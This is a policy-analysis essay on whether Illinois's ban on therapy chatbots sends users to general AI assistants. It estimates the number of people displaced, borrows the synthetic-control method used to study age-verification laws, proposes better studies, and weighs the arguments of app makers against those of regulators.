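Illinois has about 10 million adults. No survey has measured how many of them used a chatbot that the act bans, so this estimate relies on a survey by Ueda and colleagues, which asked people to name up to three resources they usually turn to for mental-health concerns. Of the 1,805 respondents, 111 (6.1%) chose chatbots for mental-health support and 343 (19%) chose general AI tools. In Illinois, 6.1% of adults would be about 615,000 people. If 40% of them turned to a general assistant, as in Britain, the act would have sent about 250,000 people to general assistants.

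Woebot's size offers a check on that. It had about 1.5 million users, which would put about 56,000 in Illinois if they were spread evenly across the country. No one lost access to Woebot because of the law, but its size is a fair guide to how many users a successful therapy chatbot gets.

| | High estimate | Estimate for an app of Woebot's size |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois adults using a banned tool | 615,000 | 56,000 |
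| Share who turn to a general assistant | 40% | 40% |
| People displaced | 250,000 | 22,000 |
| Compared with the 1.6 million who already use AI for mental health | 16% | 1.4% |

The 1.6 million in the last row is KFF's 16% applied to the same 10 million adults. Even on the high estimate of displacement, about six people in Illinois would already have been using AI for their mental health for every one the law displaced. On the low estimate, the ratio would be more than 70 to one.

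The true figure could exceed the high estimate, because the 40% comes from one small survey in another country. If every user switched, the figure would be 615,000. But most of the inputs push the estimate up. Ueda and colleagues' sample is younger and more comfortable online than the Illinois public. Their examples of chatbots marketed for mental-health support include Replika, a companion chatbot that the act doesn't clearly cover. The calculation also assumes that every therapy chatbot left the state, although Earkick didn't, and that none of the people who switched were already using a general assistant.

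Critics of the act can fairly reply that this counts only people who lose a tool now, while a ban also stops people from moving to a better one later. If a company released a therapy chatbot in 2028 that clearly outperformed general assistants, some of the 1.6 million would switch to it if they could. In Illinois they couldn't, so the act would keep them on general assistants even though it hadn't sent them there.

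The effect of restrictions depends on how many people would switch to general assistants. In October 2025, when therapy chatbots were legal in most of the country, three times as many people turned to general tools as to specialised ones. Most people seem to use the assistant they already have. A much better specialised product, or one that insurers paid for, might change that.

### The missing before-and-after study

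No before-and-after data from Illinois or Nevada seem to exist, and commentators have mostly argued from what is possible. Popular Science's *Illinois’ ban on AI therapy won’t stop people from asking chatbots* makes its argument in its title. In the University of Illinois' *Q&A with Sara Gerke*, Gerke points out that some apps had left the state while patients could still turn to ChatGPT. Both are right that patients can use general assistants, but that isn't evidence of how many have done so because of the law.

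The surveys can't show whether restrictions send people to general assistants. McBain and colleagues compared regions in November 2025 and found somewhat lower use in the Midwest than in the South, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Illinois has under a fifth of the Midwest's population, so perhaps 40 of their 230 Midwestern respondents lived there.

Comparing Illinois before and after August 2025 would also mislead, because AI use is rising nationwide. The share of young people across the country who had ever asked AI for this kind of help rose from 13% to 19% between the two surveys. A before-and-after comparison would make any state law passed in that time appear to have sent residents to chatbots.

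Researchers have addressed this problem for a different kind of law. Louisiana began requiring pornography sites to check users' ages in January 2023, and many other states followed. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) used a method called synthetic control to estimate the laws' effects. For each state with a law, the researchers combined data from states without one, choosing the mix so that its past matched the state's past. The gap between the state and the mix after the law starts is the estimated effect. If use of a product then grew by 13% in the state and by 10% in the mix, the estimated effect would be three percentage points.

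They measured Google searches, which had closely tracked actual visits for the two largest sites. Three months after the laws took effect, searches for the largest site that complied or left the state were 51% lower than in the twins. Searches for its main rival, which ignored the laws, were 48% higher, and searches for VPNs were 24% higher. The team registered its hypotheses and main analysis in advance, and repeated the analysis with thousands of combinations of other reasonable choices. The published version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026), reports the same figures.

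Each percentage is relative to that site's own starting point, so the two figures don't show that nearly everyone switched. If the first site had started with 100 searches a week and the second with 60, the first would have lost 51 and the second gained 29. The researchers think overall consumption probably fell.

The study's method is useful here, but its results should not be applied to therapy. The two pornography sites offer nearly the same thing, so a user who meets an age check loses little by going to the other. Someone who leaves a therapy chatbot for a general assistant may lose months of conversations and is moving to a different kind of product, though one that many therapy chatbot users already use. The pornography sites were also among the 20 most visited in the country, whereas a therapy app may have too few users in one state to show up in search data. Search data can show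 where people went but not whether they were worse off, which is the most important part of the displacement objection.

A similar study of Illinois and Nevada would need better data than Google provides. Searches for the app Ash are mixed with searches for the tree and the first name, and Google's data are unreliable for rare searches. The app companies could supply weekly users by state. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could count conversations about distress by state, much as OpenAI and Anthropic scanned chats for Transluce. Insurance claims would show whether more people saw a therapist. Researchers would leave the other states with bans out of the twins, then repeat the comparison for each remaining state as if it had passed the law too. If states such as Ohio and Georgia often showed gaps as large as the one in Illinois, the Illinois gap would not be evidence that the law had an effect.

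Even with these data, the state totals might not settle the question. An extra 250,000 users in Illinois would probably be noticeable, but an extra 22,000 on top of 1.6 million almost certainly wouldn't be.

Following individuals would be more informative. Before the next state's ban takes effect, independent researchers could recruit users of a therapy chatbot in that state and users of the same app in states without a ban. They would ask both groups which assistants they already use and whether they see a therapist, and give them a standard depression questionnaire. They would repeat the questions and the questionnaire one, three and six months after the ban. If 30% of the group that lost the app started using a general assistant for support, and 20% of the other group did too, the ban would account for only 10 of the 30 percentage points. The British survey didn't allow this subtraction,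 and Stamatis and colleagues themselves recommend following users over time alongside a comparison group.

### What each side is arguing for

The people who fear that restrictions will push users to general assistants are mostly app makers and researchers who build or study therapy tools. Their best argument would hold even if few people switched. People in distress will use software because it is immediate and cheap, and legislators can only influence whether their options include products that clinicians helped design. Karin Andrea Stephan of Earkick told Newsday that millions of people use these tools and are "not going back". Stamatis and colleagues add that rules restricting purpose-built tools usually leave general assistants alone, so they may increase exposure to those assistants. Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the work on Therabot, argues that a ban protects an existing system that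 is failing people. His objection is harder to dismiss because he has no product in Illinois to defend and has called for much greater caution in the field.

Regulators and professional bodies base their position on what therapy involves. Mario Treto Jr., whose department enforces the Illinois act, told Newsday that therapy takes empathy, clinical judgement and ethical responsibility, none of which AI can currently truly replicate. Scott Parker of the California Psychological Association, quoted in *California State Senate Approves Legislation to Protect Against Dangerous AI Therapy Products* from Senator Steve Padilla's office, wanted technology to enhance the therapeutic relationship without replacing it. On this view, the lack of rules for ChatGPT is a reason to write some rather than to let other companies sell unproven therapy.

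Several people on this side do want those rules. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association has suggested that federal agencies could restrict how chatbots are marketed, limit addictive design and make companies report users' suicidal thoughts. Wright accepts that a chatbot with a scientific basis and human monitoring could help people before they reach a crisis, but said in 2025 that the market didn't offer one. Aldhalimi concludes that regulating only clinicians or only products is not enough, and calls for a federal minimum standard. Padilla pursued both kinds of law in California, with crisis duties for companion chatbots in 2025 and limits on AI therapy in 2026.

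This reply is a persuasive answer to the demand for repeal. A state can ban therapy chatbots and also require general assistants to respond properly to someone in crisis, and the second rule would help both the 1.6 million and anyone the ban displaced. The reply is a less persuasive defence of the Illinois act, which removed the specialised products and put no clear duty on the general ones. A federal standard still doesn't exist, so it couldn't help a 19-year-old who lost access to Ash in Illinois in August 2025.

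App makers tend to assume that their products are safer than general assistants. Limbic's study supports this, but it tested older models, and general assistants have improved since. Nobody seems to have run a trial that randomly assigns people with mild depression to a therapy chatbot or a current general assistant and measures their symptoms a few months later. If the two groups did equally well, users would lose little when therapy chatbots were banned, and app makers would lose their best argument against the bans. If the therapy chatbot did clearly better, Illinois would be keeping a useful treatment from people who often have no therapist to see.
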